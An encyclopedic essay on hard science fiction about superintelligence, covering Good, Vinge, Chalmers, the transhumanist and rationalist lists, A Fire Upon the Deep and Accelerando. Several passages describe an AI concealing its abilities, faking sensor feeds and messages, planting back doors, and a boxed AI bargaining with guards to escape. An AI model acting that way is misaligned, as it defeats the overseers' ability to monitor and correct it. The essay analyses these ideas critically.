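# Hard science fiction of superintelligence, self-improvement and uploaded minds

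## Hard science fiction, the singularity and the groups that read it

Hard science fiction tries to keep its invented technology consistent with known science, or at least with its own stated rules. From the 1980s to the 2010s, several of its writers, chiefly Vernor Vinge, Greg Egan, Charles Stross and Peter Watts, wrote novels about machines that improve themselves, people who live on as software, and successors that surpass humanity. Some of the novels' keenest readers belonged to small online communities whose members expected such things to happen, and a few of those readers later worked on AI safety.

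A novel's content, its author's beliefs and its influence are separate matters. Vinge published a nonfiction forecast about superhuman machines, then set his best-known novel in a galaxy whose physics he invented so that the forecast would not apply there.

### Extrapolation as a method

The book reviewer P. Schuyler Miller seems to have coined the term "hard science fiction" in November 1957, in the magazine *Astounding*. Westfahl (1993) traces the term from there in *The Closely Reasoned Technological Story*, and finds the genre's working rule in a 1953 essay by the novelist Hal Clement. Clement treats hard science fiction as a game in which readers look for statements that conflict with current science, and the author tries to leave them as few as possible. A cautious author can win by staying in the near future with machines that engineers already plan. The more admired approach is to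 build the most spectacular world that the known facts allow, but this is risky. Readers of Larry Niven's *Ringworld* worked out that his giant ring could not hold its position around its star, and Niven had to add stabilising rockets in a sequel.

In practice, writers follow the rule loosely. The SF Encyclopedia's *Hard SF* notes that stories with this label often include telepathy or faster-than-light travel, so its criterion is only that a story respect the scientific spirit and offer natural rather than supernatural explanations. It adds that almost all hard SF assumes the problems in the story have solutions. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a mind too clever for any human reader to follow.

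Writers who extrapolated from computers ran into the problem of superhuman minds early. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, sold "Bookworm, Run!" to *Analog* (the renamed *Astounding*) in 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee with surgically raised intelligence and a link to a government database. The obvious sequel would have given a human the same link, but Vinge never wrote it. He explained why in a 1987 story collection, in a passage that *Vinge's Law* reproduces. He had once tried "something similar", and the rejection letter from *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In later retellings, Campbell rejected the sequel itself, which is not quite what Vinge reported. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

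Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's reasoning silly, since he had printed stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison is limited, because an author can write about a rocket by knowing what it does, whereas a character's clever decisions have to come from the author. Speed is easier to fake, since, as Niven remarked, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. So Campbell was probably wrong about stories that show a superhuman mind from outside, and nearly right about stories told from within one. AI researchers later formalized the same difficulty as the problem of predicting an agent smarter than oneself.

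### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the reason to expect such minds, an idea he had been working toward since 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

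The version that everyone quotes is three years younger. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was hardly writing a warning. The argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
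2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. Therefore, once the first ultraintelligent machine exists, an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that people often leave out when they quote him.

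The philosopher David Chalmers tightened the argument decades later in *The Singularity* (2010). Step 3 shows only that the machine is a better designer than humans, not that it can design a machine better than itself. Chalmers reasons that people designed the first machine, so anything better than the best human design is also better than that machine. The same reasoning applies to its successor. He divides the path to superintelligence into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as a person, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. By superintelligence he means a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

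Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to build a better one, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. Good had already considered lack of interest in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let it enlarge itself instead. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling.

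The argument is weakest on how much the machines would improve. Steps 1 to 4 do not rule out a sequence in which each gain is half the size of the one before, so the machines could improve forever and never get far. Later growth models and most of the serious criticism concern this point. The argument also depends on intelligence being one thing that varies along a scale, which Chalmers assumes for simplicity.

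A second argument, about speed, often accompanies Good's. Suppose processors double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made this argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed it into a few lines in 1996. Physics would stop the process at some point, as Chalmers says, though perhaps very far above human level. This speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

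### Vinge's singularity

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference, and put it into print the following January in a column for the magazine *Omni*. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge writes that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past, which he compares to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He then writes that this makes it impossible for novelists to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

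The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs, according to a 1958 obituary. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress becoming too fast to follow. For Vinge, the essence was the arrival of something smarter than people, which was the source of the strangeness.

Ten years after the column he gave the full case at a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, names four routes to superhuman intelligence:

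- computers that "wake up";
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces so close that user and machine amount to one superhuman thinker;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

All but the biological route depend on better hardware, which had been improving along a steady curve for decades. Vinge extrapolated from that curve and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers objects to such forecasts, arguing that software has held AI back more than hardware has. Vinge partly shared this view, since he expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after machines had overtaken the brain in raw power. He also acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, hardware performance would level off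 early in the new century and the event would never come.

The essay says that hard SF writers like himself were perhaps the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future that would arrive soon. He later made the same complaint more mildly to Salon (1999), saying that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that did not come true for 20 or 30 years.

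Vinge usually illustrates how unintelligible the world after the singularity would be by saying, as he does again in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, that one could explain the present day to Mark Twain in a day or two but could never explain it to a goldfish. Good's argument does not establish this by itself. It shows that machines would get smarter, but a person can know a good deal about the results of a process without following each step. Vinge himself makes several predictions about that world. He thinks nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up, just as a person shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly could find a way out over the years. He expects that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He also expects minds that can merge and split. A friend of his in robotics,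 who intended to ride the curve of progress, said the new world would be unintelligible to those left behind but not to anyone riding it.

Vinge's essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence stays with the weak kind, which is also the kind a novelist can write.

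Novelists have found several ways around the difficulty of depicting a world after the singularity. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that a big enough disaster would work, because it sets technology back to a level a writer can describe. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* lists other methods, such as ending the book just before the event or telling it through bystanders whom the change has passed over. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial years in suspended time and emerge to an empty Earth.

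Fiction explored some of these ideas before they had a name. Chalmers points to "The Last Evolution" (1932), a story in which machines create better machines. Its author, John W. Campbell, later wrote the rejection letter. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, a military supercomputer loses interest in war and lectures humans on their shortcomings. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1983, expanded in 1985), engineered cells remake the human race very quickly, with no computer involved.

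### Uploading

Uploading would copy an existing mind rather than build a new one. A device would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections. Software would turn the record into a working model of how each part acts on the others. A computer would run the model, which should then remember, reason and talk as the person did. Because the result would be a file, its holder could pause it, speed it up or copy it. The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea to a wide audience in *Mind Children* (1988), where a robot surgeon works down through a conscious patient's brain, simulating each layer and checking the simulation before removing the tissue.

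The argument that this could work is that the brain is a machine, people will one day be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be an AI. Chalmers uses this argument to support his first premise because it requires no theory of intelligence, only a good enough copy of the brain. Some critics, including the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that any computer could emulate a brain. The philosopher John Searle accepts that a program might behave exactly like the person but denies that this would give it a mind. Chalmers can set Searle's objection aside when he discusses what machines will do to the world, because only their behaviour matters there, but a novelist with an uploaded narrator has to address it.

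Copying also puts identity in doubt, because if two computers run the same scan, each has an equal claim to be the original person. Growth raises the same doubt more slowly. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview, Vinge told Kelly that a mind of fixed size would turn into a tape loop if it lived for 10,000 years, so an immortal would have to keep growing. He compared the self to a thimble of indigo dye tipped into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic.

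### The communities

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their movement grew in California in the late 1980s, and their email list opened in 1991. Muehlhauser (2012) writes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public. Vinge had an exchange with the group in 1998.

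SL4 was an email list that Yudkowsky founded in the early 2000s for people already comfortable with the idea of the singularity. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale of how advanced a future a person can hear about without alarm. Many members were singularitarians, who expected the singularity and thought people should work to bring it about or make it go well. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, which *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes as an attempt to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good rather than bad.

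LessWrong is a web forum that opened in 2009, with Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking as its core. It became the centre of the rationalist community, whose members try to correct their own biases and reason with probabilities. It was also an early venue for debate about AI safety. Muehlhauser posted his history of arguments about AI risk there, and its reference list includes Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* alongside papers by Good and Alan Turing.

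### The novels

The main books, by date:

- 1989–1997: Dan Simmons, *Hyperion* and its sequels, with a secretive society of AIs called the TechnoCore
- 1992: Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a hostile superintelligence wakes
- 1994: Greg Egan, *Permutation City*, about uploaded people, whom Egan calls Copies
- 1997: Greg Egan, *Diaspora*, about a civilisation of software citizens
- 2005: Charles Stross, *Accelerando*, which follows one family through the singularity
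- 2006: Peter Watts, *Blindsight*, about intelligence without consciousness
- 2010: Greg Egan, *Zendegi*, which mocks the singularitarians
- 2010–2014: Hannu Rajaniemi, *The Quantum Thief* and its sequels, with a collective of copied minds called the Sobornost
- 2012: Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comedy on the same subject

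## Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep: a hostile superintelligence

*A Fire Upon the Deep* came out in April 1992, about a year before Vinge presented his singularity paper at NASA's symposium, and it shared the 1993 Hugo Award for best novel. It is an adventure story with starship chases and a medieval war between packs of intelligent dogs. Its first few pages also show how careful people could lose control of a machine.

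A research team wakes a malign superintelligence that becomes known as the Blight. One ship escapes, carrying children and something that might stop the Blight, and lands on a planet of doglike aliens. A librarian named Ravna Bergsndot, a revived spaceman named Pham Nuwen and two plantlike traders then race the Blight's fleet to the ship.

### The Zones of Thought

Vinge expected superhuman machines soon, which left him with no far future to write about. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, describes the Zones of Thought as his way out. In the novel's galaxy, physical law changes with distance from the centre, and so does the upper limit on how clever anything can be. There are four regions:

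- The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic core, and even human-level thought fails there. Pham Nuwen's last expedition strayed into their edge. Its ships dropped out of contact one by one, and Pham remembers the survivors "staggering around at about IQ 60".
- The Slow Zone contains Earth. People can think there, but nothing travels faster than light and machines do not become minds.
- The Beyond allows faster-than-light travel and machines as intelligent as people. Millions of species live there and exchange messages over the Known Net.
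- The Transcend takes in the outer reaches of the spiral arms and the dark between galaxies. Superhuman minds, which the characters call Powers, can exist only there.

The boundaries between the zones are gradual. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* places superhuman AIs in the Beyond, and the novel has nearly superhuman beings near the top of that zone. But Ravna reflects that building a truly superhuman mind requires going to the Transcend.

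The Zones protect people because a Power cannot keep its intelligence as it descends. Its machines get worse on the way down, and below a certain depth they stop working. Human characters can therefore outrun a superintelligence by fleeing towards the galactic centre, and the plot moves in that direction. Ravna compares the lower Zones to a deep ocean and the Powers to creatures at the surface, who sometimes fish or spill poison but cannot effectively reach the bottom. She thinks that without this protection, human-level minds would probably not exist.

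Clute (2020), in an introduction to a reissue, traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region that had slowed electrical and chemical processes, and everyone on Earth becomes cleverer. Vinge turned Anderson's single event into permanent geography. He first used it in "The Blabber", a novella set after the novel, which he wrote over the Christmas break of 1987–88.

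The Zones have no basis in real science. They qualify as hard SF only in the looser sense that Vinge states the rules and keeps to them. He knew their weak points, and in his manuscript notes he asked whether he had made it plausible that the speed of light and the limits of thought should change together. One of his test readers answered, "Not really, so far." The two have no obvious connection, but a story with both starships and surviving humans needs them to change together.

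### How the Blight wakes

A Fire Upon the Deep (Vinge, 1992) opens at a dim red star just past the edge of the Beyond, where Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, has found an archive that dropped off the networks about five billion years ago. The "archaeologist programmers" sent to study it bring their families and expect to stay one to five years. They plan to learn a secret or two that will make their people rich, then sell the location. They know the stories about such places and joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb. They are wary of building a network link in case some Power seizes the find. They use their own computers, which they trust, and reason that a library is not alive and runs no programs.

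The archive contains recipes for building things, with translation keys that make them easy to follow. The team uses them to build data structures, then a local network faster than anything at home, then more nodes, which they modify according to further recipes. After about a year the network has passed the human level, "almost without the humans realizing". By then the computers the team brought are only front ends to equipment they built from the recipes.

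Two fugitive programs tell the reader what is happening. They are copies of two staff members, Sjana and Arne Olsndot, made a few weeks earlier, when the team began running what Vinge calls ego-level programs. The copies know that the new mind is three days old and that it will fake every camera image and the news in every message from home until it is ready. They also know that the landing field holds only an armed frigate and an empty freighter because there have been no supply flights for six months, a safety precaution the team found in the archive.

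The real Sjana and Arne have become suspicious and confer in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching. Over several days, the humans put their children into cold sleep aboard the freighter under cover of routine preparations for departure. The Blight notices but lets them continue, since it still has a use for the humans and is less than an hour from spreading to other stars. Then it checks their oldest database one last time and finds an inventory entry for a data container, loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours before. It abandons its schedule, rebuilds itself within about ten seconds and disposes of everyone still on the ground.

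The frigate's crew have switched off most of their sensors and refuse all signals, but one sensor has to stay on because the star drive cannot jump safely without it. The Blight shines a communications laser on that sensor to reach a back door it planted earlier. It gets aboard with milliseconds to spare but fails to capture the ship, because the jump is a mechanical cascade that no software can halt. The frigate burns, and the freighter jumps away, hardly noticed by the Blight.

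The team's first mistake was to run code that nobody understood. Later in the book, Pham asks why the researchers didn't stop when the work began to deviate from the old records, if they were comparing the two. One of the plantlike traders explains that recipes meant for the Transcend cannot be properly examined anywhere else, and that they become sentient when they run on the devices they describe. The researchers therefore couldn't learn much about the finished system without running a test powerful enough to cause the accident. The same reasoning applies to any system that behaves differently at full power, even in a world without Zones.

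Their second mistake was to trust isolation. The lab is more than a hundred light-years from Straum. That distance might have protected Straum for a while, but it leaves the lab's staff without outside help and doesn't protect them, because all their instruments and messages pass through the machine they are watching. Ravna guesses from a hundred similar cases how such disasters usually unfold. The machine leaks onto the lab's network and distorts the information there, so that the most cautious staff look incompetent. False alarms then lead the others to build more powerful devices with fewer safeguards. The prologue shows the false information but none of this internal politics, so that part remains her conjecture.

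The third mistake was noticing too late. Some of the staff did notice, and then acted about as well as anyone could. But by then each hour was longer for the Blight than all the time before it, and human vigilance alone would not have got the freighter out. When the Blight later examines itself, it finds blind spots that somebody had installed from the beginning. The humans had also woken the Blight's old enemy, which was held in the same archive.

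The Blight grows very fast, but its growth differs somewhat from the intelligence explosion Good described, in which the machine has to invent each improvement. The Blight is using an existing design to regain powers it had five billion years ago, and the slow part of the work was over before the humans arrived. The episode therefore makes a takeoff lasting hours more believable only where a design is already available.

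In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls an early draft in which Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight to avoid losing a war. He dropped that version because the plot around it was weak, and made greed the motive instead. His notes on the prologue show that he was uneasy with the change, because he did not want to disparage the pursuit of wealth and thought the war version had at least been "morally improper". He then toned down the greed in a way he called mildly repugnant to him, so readers who take the opening as his case against commercial recklessness are relying on a motive he tried to soften.

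### What the Blight does with its freedom

The Blight takes people over and uses them, first in Straumli Realm and then in other civilisations. The traders, who stopped at Straum soon after the disaster, noticed that certain officials had begun to behave as if someone else controlled them. Clute calls the conquered populations "puppets".

The traders are themselves vulnerable to the Blight. They are Skroderiders, a species that looks like small trees and rides wheeled carts that provide mobility and short-term memory. The carts are ancient, and other species consider the Riders among the most stable and trustworthy merchants in the Beyond. Pham and Ravna learn that the Blight helped design the carts during its earlier life and can convert any Rider. Buyers who check a product for tampering usually suspect its most recent handlers, but this tampering is older than nearly every living species.

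The Blight also kills other Powers. The one that matters to the plot is Old One, which has rented much of the capacity of Relay, the communications hub where Ravna works, to follow the news from Straum. Its spokesman is Pham, whom it helped to reassemble from a wreck. Old One dismisses the Blight as a "wimpy cur" that could never kill another Power. Over several weeks, the Blight drifts a few grams of self-replicating material into Relay, timing the outbreak to coincide with a conventional attack. Old One realises too late that the fighting at Relay is a diversion and that the Blight is consuming it in the Transcend. Old One is more intelligent than any human, but it makes much the same mistake as the researchers, judging the danger by how the Blight has looked so far.

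The Blight issues propaganda over the Known Net, which its users also call the Net of a Million Lies. Vinge modelled the Net on Usenet, the discussion system of the time, and reproduces its messages with headers, relay paths and doubtful translations. Users can check little of what they read. Some posters claim that the Blight spreads through humans, and a fleet calling itself the Alliance for the Defense acts on this claim and destroys Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. The Blight benefits without attacking Sjandra Kei itself. It need not have planted the rumour, since frightened people who knew only that humans had woken it could have reached the same conclusion on their own.

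In his 2024 tribute *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, the economics writer Noah Smith reads the Blight politically, calling it a "fascism virus" and authoritarianism in its elemental form. This reading fits the Blight's methods and Vinge himself, whose 1980s fiction Smith describes as staunchly libertarian. It explains the prologue less well, because nobody there wants to rule anyone and the trouble comes from a technical misjudgement.

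### Godshatter and Countermeasure

As Old One dies, it forces as much of itself as it can into Pham's brain. The characters call these fragments godshatter, a word that Yudkowsky later borrowed for a different purpose. Godshatter is not a person and, as Pham describes it, not especially smart. He sits staring at a display for hours at a time while it uses his brain as a processor. This may produce an instant of thought at a Power's level, which he does not remember afterwards.

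Once Pham knows that the Riders can be converted, he becomes afraid. He locks the two Rider traders out of the ship's controls and rewrites its automation to include his own traps and overrides. One of the traders complains to Ravna that Pham is making an unreliable system worse. Three weeks later, the ship has a series of interlocking failures. A fire destroys the workshop while the status displays still show green, and the ship loses half its water to space. Pham could not prove that the trader was loyal, but refusing his help nearly killed them all, and Pham concedes that he balanced the risks badly.

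The freighter's secret cargo is Countermeasure, which looks like mould growing on the walls of the hold. A military intelligence company on the Net works out roughly what happened. Long ago somebody defeated the Blight, destroyed every copy they could find and scattered a defence program through the galaxy's archives in case they had missed one. Countermeasure comes from that defence. It is a machine from the Transcend that can work at the bottom of the Beyond without being conscious, but it needs the godshatter to aim it.

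With Pham directing it, Countermeasure draws its power from the local sun, which goes dark. It first pulls back the boundary of the Slow Zone, so the pursuing fleet speeds up. The boundary then returns as a wave that sweeps outward for thousands of light-years. The fleet is left thirty light-years from its target with no faster-than-light drive and no ship built for fast sublight travel, so the journey would take a thousand years. Pham dies. Every civilisation the wave covers loses the machines it depended on, and Ravna thinks of Countermeasure as a saviour that is about to kill a million civilisations. Trillions die, most of whom had nothing to do with Straum.

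The characters counter the Blight by removing the conditions under which it can think, rather than by outwitting it. The closest equivalent on Earth would be to take away everyone's advanced computers, which might work, but people would hesitate to do it until very late. The SF Encyclopedia points out that the danger remains even after the characters act. In the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the rescued children try to prepare the dogs' planet for the Blight's return.

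### Why the other Powers leave people alone

Most Powers are very different from the Blight. Few stay in touch with lesser beings for more than five or ten years, and Old One got its name by doing so for eleven. Powers lose interest, turn into something else or die. Ravna suspects that superhuman minds change too fast to last. Some Powers are malevolent and some playful, but nearly all have better things to do than exterminate "cockroaches in the wild".

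According to the intelligence company, other destructive Powers have been almost as strong as the Blight, but the Blight is unusually stable. It shows no sign of developing, so it may never tire of controlling the upper Beyond. In that respect it is less than an ordinary Power. Its lasting wish to dominate creatures far below it belongs to one ancient design, and nothing in the novel suggests that superintelligence in general leads to such a wish. The account of the lab, where instructions can't be tested and a machine conceals its abilities until nobody can stop it, applies more easily outside the novel. Neither problem requires malice, and a machine with any goal that people might interrupt would have the same reason to hide its abilities.

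The indifference of the ordinary Powers is harmless to people only because of the Zones. A Power has little to gain from regions where it cannot think, so it does not compete with people for the matter and energy there. In a universe with the same physics everywhere, as ours seems to have, a mind with no interest in humans might still want the planet they live on.

### Running code from aliens

Astronomers have considered a hazard much like the one at the High Lab. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, ask whether people could make a complex message from another civilisation safe before studying it. They do not cite Vinge, and the only fiction in their reference list is *2001: A Space Odyssey*, mentioned for its buried probe on the Moon. Their sources are earlier papers on decontaminating signals and the literature on keeping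 an AI in a box, so the paper is not evidence that the novel influenced the field.

They argue that people can print a short message and read it on paper, but would need a computer for a long one, and then reading the message can no longer be separated from running it. Even the typesetting system TeX is a full programming language, and anyone who decompresses a file is executing the sender's instructions. Suppose that the message contains an AI which offers to answer questions about the galactic library. A cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The experiment is pointless unless someone talks to the AI, and those conversations lead to bargaining. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for ten percent more computing power, or speak at night to a guard whose daughter is dying. Word leaks out, and a movement forms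 to release the AI.

They conclude that if the AI has any chance of escape in each period, it will get out eventually. If the chance is *p* per period, the probability that the AI is still inside after *n* periods is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. At one in a thousand per month, escape becomes more likely than not after about 58 years. This assumes that *p* stays the same and that nobody sets off the bombs. If the chance starts at one percent a year and halves every year, the total chance of escape never exceeds two percent. The conclusion "impossible to decontaminate with certainty" is fair, but claiming that escape is certain requires a further assumption about the jailers.

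Despite the paper's grim title, Hippke and Learned conclude that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the paper's warning in a passage on astronomy, including the line that a risk-averse recipient would have to destroy complex messages, but omits the encouragement.

Vinge's trap differs from theirs, in which the alien AI is a known prisoner that bargains for its freedom, and a warden who never gives in might hold it. The few researchers at the High Lab who realise what they have woken do so only when it already controls their instruments, and by then firmness in negotiation would not help them.

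### Marooned in Realtime and A Deepness in the Sky

Smith observes that Vinge had kept his characters away from superintelligence six years before *A Fire Upon the Deep* by moving them through time. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people can shut themselves inside "bobbles", spheres in which no time passes, and come out years or ages later. Those who were inside when everyone else disappeared come out to an empty Earth, which the SF Encyclopedia likens to an abandoned playground. The survivors have a murder among themselves to solve, but none of them witnessed the disappearance. This is the most consistent way to write about an event that one believes nobody can describe. But it leaves the reader no mechanism to examine, and even the claim that humanity moved on to something greater is inferred from an empty planet.

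*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place some 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, entirely within the Slow Zone. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that its characters think the Slow Zone is the whole universe, so they take the absence of thinking machines for granted. In his notes to the earlier novel, Vinge wrote that a human-level machine might be possible there in theory, but would take longer to set up than civilisations normally last. One of the book's two human cultures, the Emergents, has found a substitute for such machines. They infect people with a brain virus and use a device like a medical scanner to make it release toxins in chosen parts of the brain. This causes a condition they call Focus, in which the victim becomes obsessed with a single speciality. Focused people translate, program and analyse data brilliantly, but they care about little else and cannot always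 be restored. Pham Nuwen, younger here, at first sees Focus as a way to finally hold an interstellar empire together. He gives up the plan once he understands what Focus does to the people who would have to run the empire.

### The series and language models

In 2026 a LessWrong user reread the series and argued that Vinge had described life with large language models without having seen one. The essay's main example is Focus, which it calls a technology for turning humans into language models. The Focused do the same jobs as language models, answer in ordinary language and share some of their faults, such as confidently making things up and following the letter of a task at the expense of its purpose. Another example is the rescued children in *The Children of the Sky*, who grew up with near-superhuman machines and now have only a starship's computer, crippled by the Slow Zone. They consider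 writing algorithms by hand a job for small children and idiots, and eventually rebel in the hope of getting their tools back.

The comparison with Focus describes well what it is like to manage such workers. An Emergent manager has a tireless expert that needs careful direction and may fix on the wrong thing, and many users of language models would recognise the situation. The mechanism is quite different. A Focused translator is one educated person who has lost most of their life outside the work, and each additional translator requires another such person. A language model learns from the writing of millions and can run in as many copies as there are computers for it. Vinge also invented Focus for a world in which software could not do this kind of work, so as a forecast it implies the opposite of what happened. The essay goes on to suggest that language models resemble "a neocortex-in-a-jar",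 and that their likeness to the Focused is a clue to how they work. The likeness cannot support that, because Focus is an invented disease and Vinge gave the Focused whatever abilities his plot required.

The comparison with the children holds up better, since it depends only on people having learned to think with a tool and never without it, not on how the machines work inside. In one scene the children cannot see why they can't just ask for a cure for a friend's illness, because they have no idea how hard it is to run an experiment. The essayist reports feeling some abilities slip away and understands why the children would risk the galaxy to get their tools back. This is one person's testimony, and the essayist says that going back would still be possible. The children don't have that option, because most of them never had the skills, and the physics of the Slow Zone keeps their machines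 from working.

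## Stross's Accelerando: an economy that outgrows people

Vinge kept superhuman minds away from his characters by inventing new physics or by having people skip the crucial years. Charles Stross, a British novelist and former journalist, depicted those years in *Accelerando*, which follows one family for most of a century. The SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* calls the book the fullest attempt yet in science fiction to show what a singularity would do to human life. In the novel, companies run by software become better at business than people are, and the companies' descendants take the planets apart for raw material.

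*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) began as nine linked stories in the magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*. The book dates the first, "Lobsters", to June 2001 and the last to December 2004. Ace Books published the novel in July 2005. The SF Encyclopedia also dates "Lobsters" to June 2001, but Stross wrote in 2026 that it came out in 2002. The encyclopedia lists a separate ebook of the story from 2002, which may explain the slip. Stross wrote the story in 1998, during the dot-com boom, and the early chapters have the mood of those years. Two of the friends he thanks for reading drafts, Cory Doctorow and Hannu Rajaniemi, later wrote their own singularity novels.

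### Lobsters and shell companies

Stross titled the first of the book's three parts "Slow Takeoff", a term for a transition to superintelligence that takes years or decades. Its hero, Manfred Macx, patents his ideas and gives them to people who will get rich from them. They support him out of gratitude, so he never pays for anything. Software agents do much of his thinking. They run on any processor with time to spare, research whatever interests him and share what they have learned with him at night. Sometimes he isn't certain that he is still human. In *Accelerando (2005)*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News (eamag, 2026), one reader recalled that Macx can barely function once he loses the glasses that connect him to his agents, and compared this to the way people now lose skills that they hand over to AI.

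In the opening story, a stranger telephones Macx, claims to be an AI working for Russian intelligence and asks for help to defect. It has learned English from children's television. The callers turn out to be California spiny lobsters, according to the plot summary by Stephens (2015) in *The Technological Singularity*. Researchers have scanned their nervous systems into a computer and enhanced them, and the lobsters want to get away from people. Macx finds them a place on an automated factory bound for space. When the factory's investor protests that the lobsters are only software, Macx replies that people will one day say the same about the investor, and that the precedent the investor sets now will decide what his own life as an upload is worth.

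In the second story, Macx has more than sixteen thousand companies, each with three directors and each a director of three others. Their regulations are a computer program, and every company passes instructions on to its children, so together they work as one large computer. It can decide, without any employees, where supplies should go, as Soviet planners tried to do. Somebody then builds a similar machine to file lawsuits against Macx. New suits arrive every sixteen seconds, and he works out that within a week they would fill every court in the United States.

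Macx offers the planning system to Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician and former professor of Marxist economics, who finds it elegant but turns it down. Vittoria grants that computers could in principle have replaced markets since the 1980s. But he says markets give people "the illusion of free will", while a system that directs what people do enslaves them to an abstract machine. Macx answers that the market is an abstract machine too, and a lousy one. He expects people to be obsolete "as economic units" within a couple of decades anyway and wants to make everyone rich before that happens, but neither man asks what the machine will do once it no longer has people to direct.

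In the second part, "Point of Inflexion", Macx's daughter Amber runs away to Jupiter orbit, builds a small state there and sends a starship to an alien communications router nearly three light years away. The ship is a slab of computers the size of a drink can, carrying a few dozen uploaded people. While they travel, eight in ten people at home move much of their thinking into the machines around them, and Mercury disappears as it is turned into solar-powered computers. The narrator says the immediate cause of humanity's fall from the top was "an attack of self-aware corporations". By the third part, "Singularity", Venus, Mars and the Moon are being turned into computers too. A few million people live on platforms beneath giant balloons in Saturn's atmosphere, and the better-informed among them are planning to leave.

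### Economics 2.0

By then capitalism has collapsed, and Economics 2.0 has replaced it. The narrator describes it as a set of superior "deterministic resource allocation algorithms", which sounds like a distant descendant of Macx's companies. In a passage that Stephens quotes, a character explains it differently. Money puts one step between what people have and what they want, since a baker who takes money doesn't have to want the customer's work. An option, the right to trade later at a fixed price, adds more steps. Economics 2.0 replaces these steps with a detailed model of what each participant desires and how much each experience is worth to them.

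People are free to join Economics 2.0, but a leaflet for new arrivals on Saturn warns that full participation requires "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Macx's grandson Sirhan says that retraining for it is about as hard as retraining as a seagull, and *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) collects the reasons he gives. Some people tried to compete by uploading and copying themselves, but this only produced more workers who thought as people do. Extensions that let somebody take full advantage of the system would break their "narrative chain of consciousness" and leave a log of bids and requests between software agents. The log is extremely efficient, but Sirhan doesn't consider it a conscious human being.

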